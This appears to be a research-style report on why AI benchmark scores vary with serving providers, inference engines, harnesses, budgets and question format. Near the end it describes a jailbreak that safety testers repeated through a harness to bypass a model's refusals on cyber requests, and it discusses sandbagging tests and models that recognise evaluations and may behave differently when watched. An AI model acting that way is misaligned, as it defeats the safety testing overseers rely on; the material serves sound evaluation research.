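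Epoch AI scored errors as failures, which makes sense for judging providers but makes the gaps between their scores larger than differences in the model's answers alone would. For its public results, Epoch AI normally resolves errors before reporting a score.

Providers also served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. New models often arrive with serving bugs that providers fix over the following weeks. Independent evaluators want to publish as soon as a model is released, so early scores for new open models probably tend to be too low.

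The format of the request also affects scores. MiniMax, another developer, reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one that most providers imitate. The figure is self-reported, but a gap this large would far exceed most differences between competing models.

Not every range of scores reveals a real effect. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, average scores on GPQA-Diamond ran from 74% to 80%. There are 198 questions, so at the midpoint of 77% Miller's formula gives

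SE = √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) = 0.030,

or about 3 points. Two independent scores would therefore have to differ by about 8.3 points (1.96 × √2 × 3.0) to be significant at the 5% level. Six points falls short. The calculation is a little too cautious, because both settings used the same questions and some of the uncertainty therefore cancels. On the other side, 74% and 80% are the extremes of several results, and extremes lie further apart than a typical pair. Epoch AI's reruns are more direct evidence: scores varied by about as much with nothing changed. The test therefore cannot show that prompts don't matter, only that 198 questions are too few to detect an effect of this size.

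The same caution applies to *Token Arena* (2026), which compared 19 services offering gpt-oss-120B and found a gap of 9.5 points between the best and worst on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 questions. That gap is about three questions. On a broader measure of quality, the gap was 4.8 points.

### Differences inside the serving software

Researchers cannot tell exactly what differs between commercial providers by comparing them. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, therefore ran five open models on their own hardware and changed only the inference engine, the program that loads a model's weights and generates text. They used five popular engines and a standard reference implementation. The largest gap was 16.6 points, for a small DeepSeek model that scored 78.5% on school mathematics with the reference implementation and 61.9% with the Ollama engine.

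Most of that gap came from hidden defaults. Ollama added an extra start-of-text marker to the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. It also applied a penalty for repeating words, which is a bad idea in mathematics, where a solution has to repeat the same numbers and symbols. Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. (The two gains overlap, so they should not be added.)

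Smaller differences remained after the researchers corrected such defaults. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, that slight difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the answer. These rounding effects raised some scores and lowered others, and no engine scored consistently higher.

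Engine choice rarely changed the order of the models, because most of their scores were far apart. Two models swapped places in only one of the 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, and the one that moved ahead led by a single question. The models had at most 30 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in the largest systems is uncertain.

Outsiders often cannot find out which software or precision a provider uses. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's platform for comparing chatbots, warns that some providers may serve lower-precision versions without saying so. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) finds that providers of the same open model also differ in speed and in how much text they accept. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose models are closed, generally do not reveal which exact version answers a chat. *API Benchmark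 Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), which compares these chatbots with the versions sold to programmers, can therefore match them only by name and documentation.

### Clues in the environment

Agents can also respond to details that the evaluator did not consider part of the test. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes an evaluation of whether an agent would choose Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, when the prompt named no provider. The agent chose Azure, but it was working under the username "azureuser", which appeared in every file path it saw. Microsoft could not tell whether the choice reflected a real preference. In folders with names like "poc" (proof of concept), agents tended to skip login checks and simplify error handling, as if the code were disposable.

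The operating system had a similar influence. Given the same vague request, several models chose Microsoft's .NET on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux. These are a practitioner's observations without published figures, so they are a guide to what to look for but not to how often it happens. The suggested remedy, which takes little effort, is to use a neutral path such as "/workspace/project" and test on the intended users' operating system.

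Gupta and colleagues found that the public containers for SWE-Bench-Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, still contained the projects' later history, including the official fixes. This favoured models that happened to look through the history, where they could find the answer. After the history was removed, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.5% to 50.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by 3.7 points and GPT-5.4's fell by 3.3. The other models' scores changed by no more than chance would explain.

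### What averaging can remove

Anthropic has seen pass rates fluctuate with the time of day, probably because providers respond more slowly under heavy traffic, but it has not measured the effect. It suggests running public evaluations at several times and on several days. A developer can protect its own tests by reserving hardware for them, which outside evaluators can't easily do.

In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no long-term drift, but they attribute about 20% of the variance in the ten-reply averages to daily and weekly cycles.

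That figure is probably mostly due to chance. The analysis tested 87 frequencies, each at the 5% level, so about four would pass on average even if no rhythm existed, and six did. Single replies had a standard deviation of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. If time made no difference, averages of ten replies would have a variance of 0.26²/10 = 0.0068. The published results imply a variance of 0.0069, so a real cycle could explain little of the variation. *GardenBench* (2026), which tests current models daily, likewise found small fluctuations over two weeks in August 2026 but no consistent trend for any model.

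Spreading runs over a week is still a sensible precaution against outages and busy periods. It averages out the differences between good and bad days, but not the points that faults cost on an average day. If a model answers a share *s* of questions correctly and the service loses a random share *q* of its answers, the expected score is

*s*(1 − *q*).

With *s* = 77% and *q* = 5%, the expected score is about 73%. Averaging over a thousand runs would estimate that 73% very precisely but would not recover the missing 4 points, because faults of this kind occur at random but can only lower the score.

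Other faults, such as a wrong default, a lost reasoning setting, a low memory ceiling or a suggestive username, have the same effect whenever the test is run. Pape and colleagues ran each configuration with twelve random seeds, and the small DeepSeek model scored 61.87% on Ollama every time. An evaluator can detect such a fault only by changing the setup, for instance by running a sample of the questions on a second provider or with twice the memory.

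## The harness and the budget

A language model only writes text. When the agent that repairs the date bug opens a file, the model writes a request, and the harness carries it out and pastes the file's contents into the next prompt. The model keeps no memory between these calls, and its only information about the task is what the harness puts in the prompt. The harness builder's decisions therefore affect every step, and any of them can determine whether the agent solves the task.

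### What the harness does at each step

Suppose that at step 3 the agent discovers a second file that also misreads dates, and that by step 40 the record of commands and output no longer fits in the prompt. If the harness deletes the oldest messages (truncation), the agent loses the discovery and fixes only one of the two files. If the harness summarises the earlier steps and continues from the summary (compaction), the summary will probably include the discovery.

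The harness also gives the model a list of tools, and a longer list is not always better. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case at the software company Vercel, where an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after engineers cut its tools from 15 to two.

Next, the harness has to turn the model's text into an action (parsing). ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a benchmark of puzzle games, accepts either prose that names a move or a structured message containing exactly one move. If a harness accepted only structured messages, some models would lose a move because of their formatting.

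If a command fails because of a brief network fault, the harness can retry it, show the model the error or ignore the failure. It also determines when to stop and whether to check the work first. If the agent submits an empty answer, one harness may reject it and give the agent another chance, while another may record a zero.

Zhang and colleagues read the logs of agents fixing software bugs in three harnesses of their own. In the barest one, agents often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of relevant details in the growing history, or broke something else. A better harness kept agents more focused, but they sometimes treated a test command that had selected no tests as evidence of success. The fullest harness flagged such commands, and the same model could then correct itself.

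### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces ARC Prize's benchmark of small games without instructions. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions it needs with the number people needed, and 100% means it completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models whose early scores were just 0.43% and 0.18%. When OpenAI examined attempts by its later model GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that this model also thought at length about each move and made little progress. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of this to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model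 could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI was testing its own model, and the figures do not show how much each change contributed.

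ARC Prize has since tested the idea itself. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the context management that the model's developer designed, which for OpenAI means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs of one model in both, on games that are not public:

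| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

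The best score in the adapter was 37 points higher than the best in the Standard harness, and the adapter was cheaper at every level of reasoning effort. Changing the effort moved the score by as much as 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 in the adapter, where there was little room to improve. ARC Prize runs each configuration once, so the small differences among the adapter's scores are probably due to chance.

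The dip at low effort is odd. It may occur because a model with no private reasoning thinks in the visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps, whereas a model on low effort does a little thinking in private, which is then lost.

Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including the site's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. So 55 points of the apparent 92-point gain came with the new model, and the other 37 came with the change of harness.

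By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Comparing these scores with earlier ones requires knowing which harness produced each.

A harness can do more than manage memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and plan inside it. They report 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, where it had scored 13.3% in the official harness. ARC Prize has not verified the result, and the method is generous: the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better score. If a model wins each game outright with probability *p*, keeping the better of two independent attempts gives an expected score of

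*p* + (1 − *p*)*p*.

At *p* = 50% this is 75%, with no gain in skill. At the 38.3% that OpenAI measured, it would be about 62%. The rule therefore probably inflates the result but is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Coding benchmarks

Harness effects in programming are smaller than this but still exceed many of the gaps between leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in SEAL, a standard harness, and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. That difference is 9.5 points, while the six leading models in SEAL were within 4.9 points of each other. Zhang and colleagues took these figures from a leaderboard run by Morph, a vendor, and the two harnesses differ in too many ways to tell which feature helped.

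Epoch AI reports that changing the harness shifts scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and finds that the choice of harness matters most for weaker models. It also affects strong models, as Astra's results show.

The largest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares agents across nine benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues report that on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a harness built for software tasks, and 34% in HAL's general-purpose harness. Between the same two harnesses, GPT-5 on medium effort fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini fell by almost 48 points. Even with only 50 tasks, a drop from 68% to 34% would be more than three standard errors.

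An effect this large does not necessarily change a ranking. Sonnet and GPT-5 each lost 34 points, so Sonnet led by 22 points in both harnesses. The roughly 14 additional points that o4-mini lost reflect an interaction between system and harness, which can change the ranking.

All of these tasks take many steps. On safety benchmarks, the average effect of a harness is small.

### The budget

Most harnesses stop an agent after a certain number of steps, tokens, minutes or dollars. The UK AI Security Institute tests hacking skill on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent must attack in many stages. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), raising the token budget on these ranges from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

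If performance is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on what the system can do. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance under the harness and budget tested. This matters for a safety threshold because, if the test stops at a hundred million tokens, an attacker who can afford a billion will use more than the test did.

It also matters whether the budget is set in steps or tokens. Zhang and colleagues gave every model 50 steps per task, but in their barest harness, GPT-5.4 used 18.9 million tokens in total and Kimi K2.6 used 60.4 million on the same tasks. A token limit could have cut Kimi K2.6 off much earlier.

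Nor does a total budget determine how to spend it. An evaluator with 100 million tokens can give the agent one long attempt or ten attempts of 10 million each. If a short attempt succeeds 10% of the time, independently, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

This figure matters only when someone can recognise the successful attempt, which is easy for a break-in and much harder for a legal opinion. One long attempt may do better if the task requires slow progress, or worse if the agent commits early to a plan that won't work.

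OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost per success. For repeated independent attempts that cost *c* each and succeed with probability *p*, this is *c*/*p*. Even if a system succeeds in only 2% of attempts, at $50 per attempt it costs $2,500 per success, which many attackers could afford.

Published comparisons often mix budgets. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 at high effort only, because the testing window was short. At the matching setting in the Standard harness, Astra scored 54.8%, not 62.7%, and even these settings match only roughly because each company defines its own effort levels. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* describes a comparison in which OpenAI's model ran at its "xhigh" setting on all 122 tasks, while the score for Anthropic's model came from its maximum setting on 113 tasks. ARC Prize's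 testing policy caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs in the table cost more than that.

### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Zhang and colleagues argue that for long tasks and models of similar strength, the harness often accounts for about as much variance as the model, or more. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis. They reason from control theory, the study of systems that correct themselves using feedback. The model chooses each action based on its input, but the harness determines the next input and how errors are reported to the model. In their view, staying on task, keeping relevant facts available and recovering quickly are therefore properties of the harness.

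If B(M,H) is the score of model M in harness H, the variance of B splits into three parts:

Var(B) = variance of the models' averages + variance of the harnesses' averages + interaction.

This applies the split from generalizability theory into σ²(s), σ²(h) and σ²(sh) to whole-benchmark scores. The thesis is that the sum of σ²(h) and σ²(sh) is larger than σ²(s).

To test it, the researchers ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal harness kept the whole history, described every tool at length and never retried a failed tool. The improved one compressed the history, trimmed the tools and retried failures. The full one added self-checks, detection of repeated actions and the ability to return to an earlier state. Average scores were:

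| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within a harness changed the score by 2.5 to 5. The average variance across harnesses was 18.48 squared points, 7.8 times the average of 2.37 across models. Both averages include the interaction between harness and model. When the variance is separated into three parts, harnesses account for about 16.7 squared points, models for 0.6, and the interaction and chance together for 1.8.

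The ratio depends heavily on which models were tested. The researchers chose these three because they were within a point of one another on a coding leaderboard, so the variance between models was small almost by design. If Kimi had scored 15 points lower in every harness, the variance across harnesses would not have changed, but the average variance across models would have been about 62 and the ratio would have fallen from 7.8 to 0.3. Zhang and colleagues do restrict their thesis to comparable models, and they acknowledge that harnesses also affect the leaderboard they used to judge comparability.

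The ratio also depends on which harnesses are compared. The researchers built all three themselves, to differ in the ways that matter according to their theory, and the minimal one lacks features that any serious product would have. Without the minimal harness, the ratio is about 3.3, which is still large enough to support the claim that harness engineering can matter more than the choice among near-equal models.

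The evidence about rankings is much weaker. The researchers count six reversals in nine comparisons, a reversal being when two models swap order between two harnesses. Six is the maximum, because any two models must be in the same order in at least two of the three harnesses. But three equally good models, ordered at random in each harness, would produce 4.5 reversals on average. Three of the six also depend on a gap of half a point, which is one extra task solved in one of two runs.

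Reruns differed by at most one task, so chance between runs explains little of the variation in scores. The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. Wang calculated that two models tested on 164 programming tasks must differ by about 8 points for the gap to be significant, even when they are compared task by task. The largest gap between models here is 5 points on 100 tasks. Applying the formula for σ²(s) to the nine scores gives a negative number, which is in effect zero. The experiment therefore shows that a better harness raises scores, but not that a harness misranks models that really differ, because there is no clear evidence that these models do.

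Most of the supporting evidence is second-hand. Besides the figures from Morph and HAL, Zhang and colleagues cite gains that companies and research groups reported for harnesses they had built or improved themselves. People rarely publish harness changes that made no difference, so these reports probably overstate the typical effect. Zhang and colleagues also did not measure the three control-theory quantities in their own experiment, so the proposed explanation remains largely untested.

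The claim that no improvement in the model can make up for missing feedback in the harness is too strong. On ARC-AGI-3, moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra added 55 points in the bare Standard harness, more than Astra gained from switching to the better harness. The two models are too far apart for this comparison to count against the main thesis, but it does show that a strong enough model can overcome much of a harness's weakness.

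### A shared harness or the best one for each model

Zhang and colleagues accept two ways of comparing models. In a locked-harness design, every model runs in the same specified harness. In a factorial design, every model runs in several harnesses, and the evaluator reports how much the scores and the models' ranking change. The smallest factorial design tests two models in two harnesses and holds everything else constant. In either case, they want evaluators to disclose the harness.

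Locking the harness ensures that a difference in scores cannot come from one developer's better engineering. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models, and warns that customising it for each model risks gradually tuning it to the test. ARC Prize's further reason is that it wants to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who built a system around it, and it thinks a future general intelligence should manage with a bare interface. When it let Astra write and run code in another harness, Astra built maze solvers and planners for particular games. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

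Tuning a harness to a particular task can inflate a model's score. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-crafted harness on a game the harness's builders knew, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. The harness evidently contained much of the solution to the first game.

Retained reasoning and compaction, by contrast, contain no knowledge of the games. OpenAI trains its models to work with both and uses them in its products, so a harness that removes them tests the model under conditions that are rare in use. A shared harness can also still favour some models over others. If it discards private reasoning, it penalises a model that relies on that reasoning more than it penalises one that writes everything in its notes. Zhang and colleagues mention a harness that was tuned around one model and produced a lower score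 with another.

Holding the harness constant leaves σ²(sh) in the comparison, and only a factorial design can measure it. The cost of testing in several harnesses varies enormously. All the runs behind Zhang and colleagues' grid cost $216 in model fees, whereas ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra alone cost about $359,000.

### Matching the harness to the claim

OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, makes the choice of harness depend on what the evaluator wants to claim:

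| Claim | Harness |
|---|---|
| The system can do tasks of this kind | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would have |
| System A outperforms system B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, in one shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance |
| The safeguards withstand attack | The strongest credible attack for the kind of attacker in question |

A bare harness can easily mislead about what a model can do. GPT-5.5 performed better with compaction on OpenAI's own cyber ranges, so a test without it would have understated the model's capability. For comparisons, OpenAI points to METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete. METR uses a small set of reusable harnesses and retested the models when it moved to new evaluation software.

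This resolves much of the dispute, because the two sides often want to support different claims. ARC Prize now reports scores from each harness separately for the same reason. Astra's 62.7% is the score to compare with other models' scores in the Standard harness, while its 99.9% is better evidence of what the model can do with its developer's own features.

OpenAI suggests Codex CLI, its open-source coding harness, as a shared harness that could be used across companies. Anyone can inspect the code, but the harness may still not be fair, because one developed alongside a company's models may well suit those models best. Supporting a claim about harnesses in general requires testing with a fixed set of harnesses from several developers.

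In tests of safeguards, the harness is part of the attack. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a jailbreak, a pattern of text that bypassed the model's refusals, and used Codex to build a harness that inserted the pattern repeatedly over a long session. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. A test that used only simple prompts would have supported a much narrower claim about safety. OpenAI also warns that a test would exaggerate the danger if it gave the attack a far larger budget than any realistic attacker has.

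## Question format and the model's recognition of a test

When a test consists of single questions with short answers, the harness has no long history to compress and few errors to recover from, but it can still change the question before the model sees it. Gringras measured the effect of such changes on safety benchmarks and found that it was small on average but very large in some cases.

The study tested the February 2026 versions of six models: Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It used four benchmarks. BBQ measures social bias, and TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The third benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench to test whether a model refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones that sound harmful. The fourth measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to think.

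Each model attempted the same 2,617 items directly and in three harnesses. In ReAct, the model can alternate between reasoning and using simple tools. In the multi-agent harness, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy may revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the results.

Gringras registered the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data, which leaves less room to pick whichever analysis looks most striking, but added the sycophancy benchmark and Mistral later. Under the plan, average differences within 2 percentage points counted as practically zero. After exclusions, 60,112 scored responses remained. The largest exclusion was 2,000 Gemini answers about sycophancy, which came from an older model than the protocol specified.

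Across the four benchmarks, the models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% in ReAct, 75.0% in the multi-agent harness and 68.6% in map-reduce. The differences for ReAct and the multi-agent harness fall within the margin. Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or one extra unsafe answer in about 14. "Unsafe" is a broad label here and includes repeating a popular myth.

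### The same items with and without options

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. In a smaller experiment, Gringras gave five of the models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended versions. Two of the item sets, the general-knowledge test MMLU and questions about AI, have no safety content.

| Items | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
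| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Without the options, the models looked 5 to 20 points safer and, on MMLU, less knowledgeable. (The result for facts about AI comes from only ten items and is compatible with an effect of about 15 points either way.)

The scoring changed along with the format. A program scored the multiple-choice answers by the letter chosen, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. The gaps therefore reflect both changes, and do not show that a model is less biased when it writes freely. A lenient judge could account for some of them. A language model audited 30 of the open-ended BBQ verdicts and found none too lenient, but Gringras considers blind regrading by people a stronger check, which the study did not include.

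Hedging is another possible explanation, since the right answer to many BBQ questions is that the passage does not give enough information. But the gap was larger, at 8.2 points, on the 28 of 60 items where the passage does contain the answer. On MMLU, the options probably help because recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. Part of the MMLU gap is an artefact, because three of the 50 questions referred to options that the open-ended version no longer had. Dropping them reduces the gap for direct calls from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

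The format can also change which model looks best. On the 70 sycophancy items, GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57% to 42% in the multiple-choice version, but Opus led by 75% to 60% in the open-ended one. Each 15-point lead is just under two standard errors if one compares only the averages. The 30-point swing between formats is about 2.6 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive because these two models are the extremes of five.

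Scoring programs can misread even a single-letter answer. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, one program accepted any standalone capital letter, so it counted replies beginning "I can determine that" as choosing option I. Correcting this error shrank the gap between two frameworks from 48 points to 15. Another program omitted the answer options from the prompt, so no model ever chose "unknown". This looked like a dramatic rise in bias until Gringras read the prompts.

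### How map-reduce loses the answer options

The map-reduce harness made a similar omission by design:

1. The model receives the whole question, with its options, and divides it into sub-questions.
2. Each worker, a fresh call to the same model, receives only its own sub-question. In 150 traced runs, option markers appeared in 75 of the original questions but in only 8 of the 423 worker prompts.
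3. The workers answer in free text, and may be answering something slightly different from the original question.
4. A final call sees the original question and options again, together with the workers' answers, and picks a letter.

The final call could overrule the workers but often did not. To test whether the missing options were the cause, Gringras put them back into every worker's prompt and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items. The table gives the number of safe answers out of 200.

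| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Opus's score had dropped from 189 to 157 and recovered to 186, so it regained 29 of the 32 answers it had lost, or 91%. Llama 4 regained none. Together the five models regained 103 of 173 lost answers, about 60%. Some of this recovery may be due to a sentence in the new prompts that told the workers to consider the options.

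The open-ended versions of BBQ and TruthfulQA produced higher scores, so losing the options cannot fully explain the drop under map-reduce. The likely difference is that those versions kept the question whole, while each map-reduce worker sees only a fragment. A small comparison on 50 BBQ items with DeepSeek supports this. Gringras's map-reduce lowered the score by 28 points, while a LangChain version whose workers also saw the original question lowered it by 4. Longer reasoning does not explain the drop either, since asking models to reason at length in a single call changed their scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points on items where map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30.

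The wording of a harness's internal prompts also affects scores. Gringras compared three chains of four calls that differed only in how insistently the prompts instructed the model to check for bias. The mildest changed BBQ scores by less than 4 points, while the most insistent lowered every model's score, by 2 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. Much of the loss came from models answering "unknown" when the passage contained the answer. These answers are scored as failures, but they reflect excess caution rather than bias.

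### What the pooled average hides

On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce appears to do nothing. The share of answers that resisted the user's opinion went from 33.8% to 34.2%. The individual models tell a different story:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
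| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

The changes add up to 2.3 points, so they average less than half a point, but their standard deviation is 13. The average would badly mislead anyone deploying Opus or Llama 4 in this harness.

The cause may be how each model divides the question. These items begin with a description of the user, and a worker that never sees the user's politics can't tailor its answer to them. Opus copied the user's views or values into its sub-questions for half of the items, and resisted sycophancy in 19% of those cases, compared with 46% of the rest. Llama 4 did so for only a quarter of the items, and resisted in 12% of those cases, compared with 36% of the rest. Gringras found this pattern after the fact, and the items where copying occurred may differ from the rest in other ways.

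A harness can cause one extra failure in 14 and still account for a tiny share of the variance in outcomes, because most of that variance comes from differences between items and from chance. In the study, the choice of benchmark accounts for 15.1% of the variance and the choice of harness for 0.5%, about 33 times less. That 0.5% is consistent with the 7.3-point drop. The four averages (75.9, 75.1, 75.0 and 68.6) have a variance of about 8.6 squared points, which is 0.4% of the variance of a safe-or-unsafe outcome that is safe 73.7% of the time (about 1,940).

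The benchmark's large share mostly reflects differences in how easy the benchmarks are. Direct answers were safe 91% of the time on BBQ and 34% on sycophancy. If every model takes every benchmark, that gap cancels out when models are compared. The interaction between model and benchmark does not cancel out, and its 1.9% share is larger than the 1.5% for lasting differences between models.

Gringras also calculated the generalizability coefficient (G) for a single overall safety score and got 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The calculation uses only five models because Gemini has no valid sycophancy data, and thousands more answers from those five would hardly narrow the interval. Reasonable changes to the analysis also change the estimate, which is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini.

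The interval is so wide that the composite could rank models well or almost at random. The study therefore does not show that the composite is unreliable, but a company citing such a composite in a release decision would need other evidence of its reliability.

### How far these results extend

The small average effects are consistent with the large harness effects on long agent tasks, because a harness has little to preserve or repair when the task is a single question. ReAct's only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt, and the models used them in about a quarter of the runs. When a harness left out something the model needed, the effect was large here too, as with DeepSeek, whose TruthfulQA scores differed by up to 47.5 points between configurations.

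Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, so the prompts and answer-extraction rules could favour Opus in ways that are hard to spot. Excluding Opus reduces the map-reduce effect from 7.3 to 5.6 points, and the small effects of the other two harnesses are no longer statistically significant. Opus also had the largest overall loss under map-reduce, which would be unexpected if the software favoured it. The software could still have raised Opus's high direct score, and an earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy items. The main finding seems sound, but Opus's lead needs to be confirmed with software that another model helped to build.

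The harnesses were also simple defaults rather than commercial products. None of the benchmarks tests for sabotage or deliberate deception, and tests that do have a further problem.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or apparent recognition, that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *r*(T) when it takes the situation for a test and at rate *r*(U) when it takes it for real use. Suppose also that it takes a share *a* of test runs, and a share *b* of real sessions, for tests. The evaluator then measures

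*a* · *r*(T) + (1 − *a*) · *r*(U),

while the rate in use is the same expression with *b* in place of *a*. Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

(*a* − *b*) · (*r*(T) − *r*(U)).

For example, a model might misbehave in 2% of the situations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real sessions for tests, the evaluator will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.2%, while the rate in real sessions is 1.8%. Repeating the test would make the 0.2% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 1.8%.

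*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which concerns a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes two suspicions a model may have during a test. A model may attack more freely than it would in reality if it thinks the computers it is attacking are simulated, which makes the test overstate the danger. But if it recognises that its own conduct is being tested, it may hold back, and the test then understates the danger.

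The error disappears if either the difference in behaviour or the difference in recognition is zero, so evaluators can check whether behaviour differs or try to make recognition equal.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked for a difference in GPT-5.5's behaviour by testing it for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. According to OpenAI's playbook, Apollo gave the model questions in a context where it understood that high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model's reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of these samples, and in none of the counterfactual versions used for comparison. Yet it scored 100% on both sets of questions and 99.6% on a related deception task.

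This result is only partly reassuring. The model had an incentive to fail and did not, but a model that recognises a test of honesty also has an incentive to answer honestly. The other 48% of samples, in which the model did not mention a test, offer a little more reassurance, since near-perfect scores mean that it answered correctly in those as well. They do not settle the matter, because the model may have recognised the test without writing so.

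A model may recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model's later answer to "was that a test?" does not reveal whether it had noticed while it was working. The paper also describes experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who manipulated test awareness directly and found that safety-related behaviour changed by different amounts and in different directions across models.

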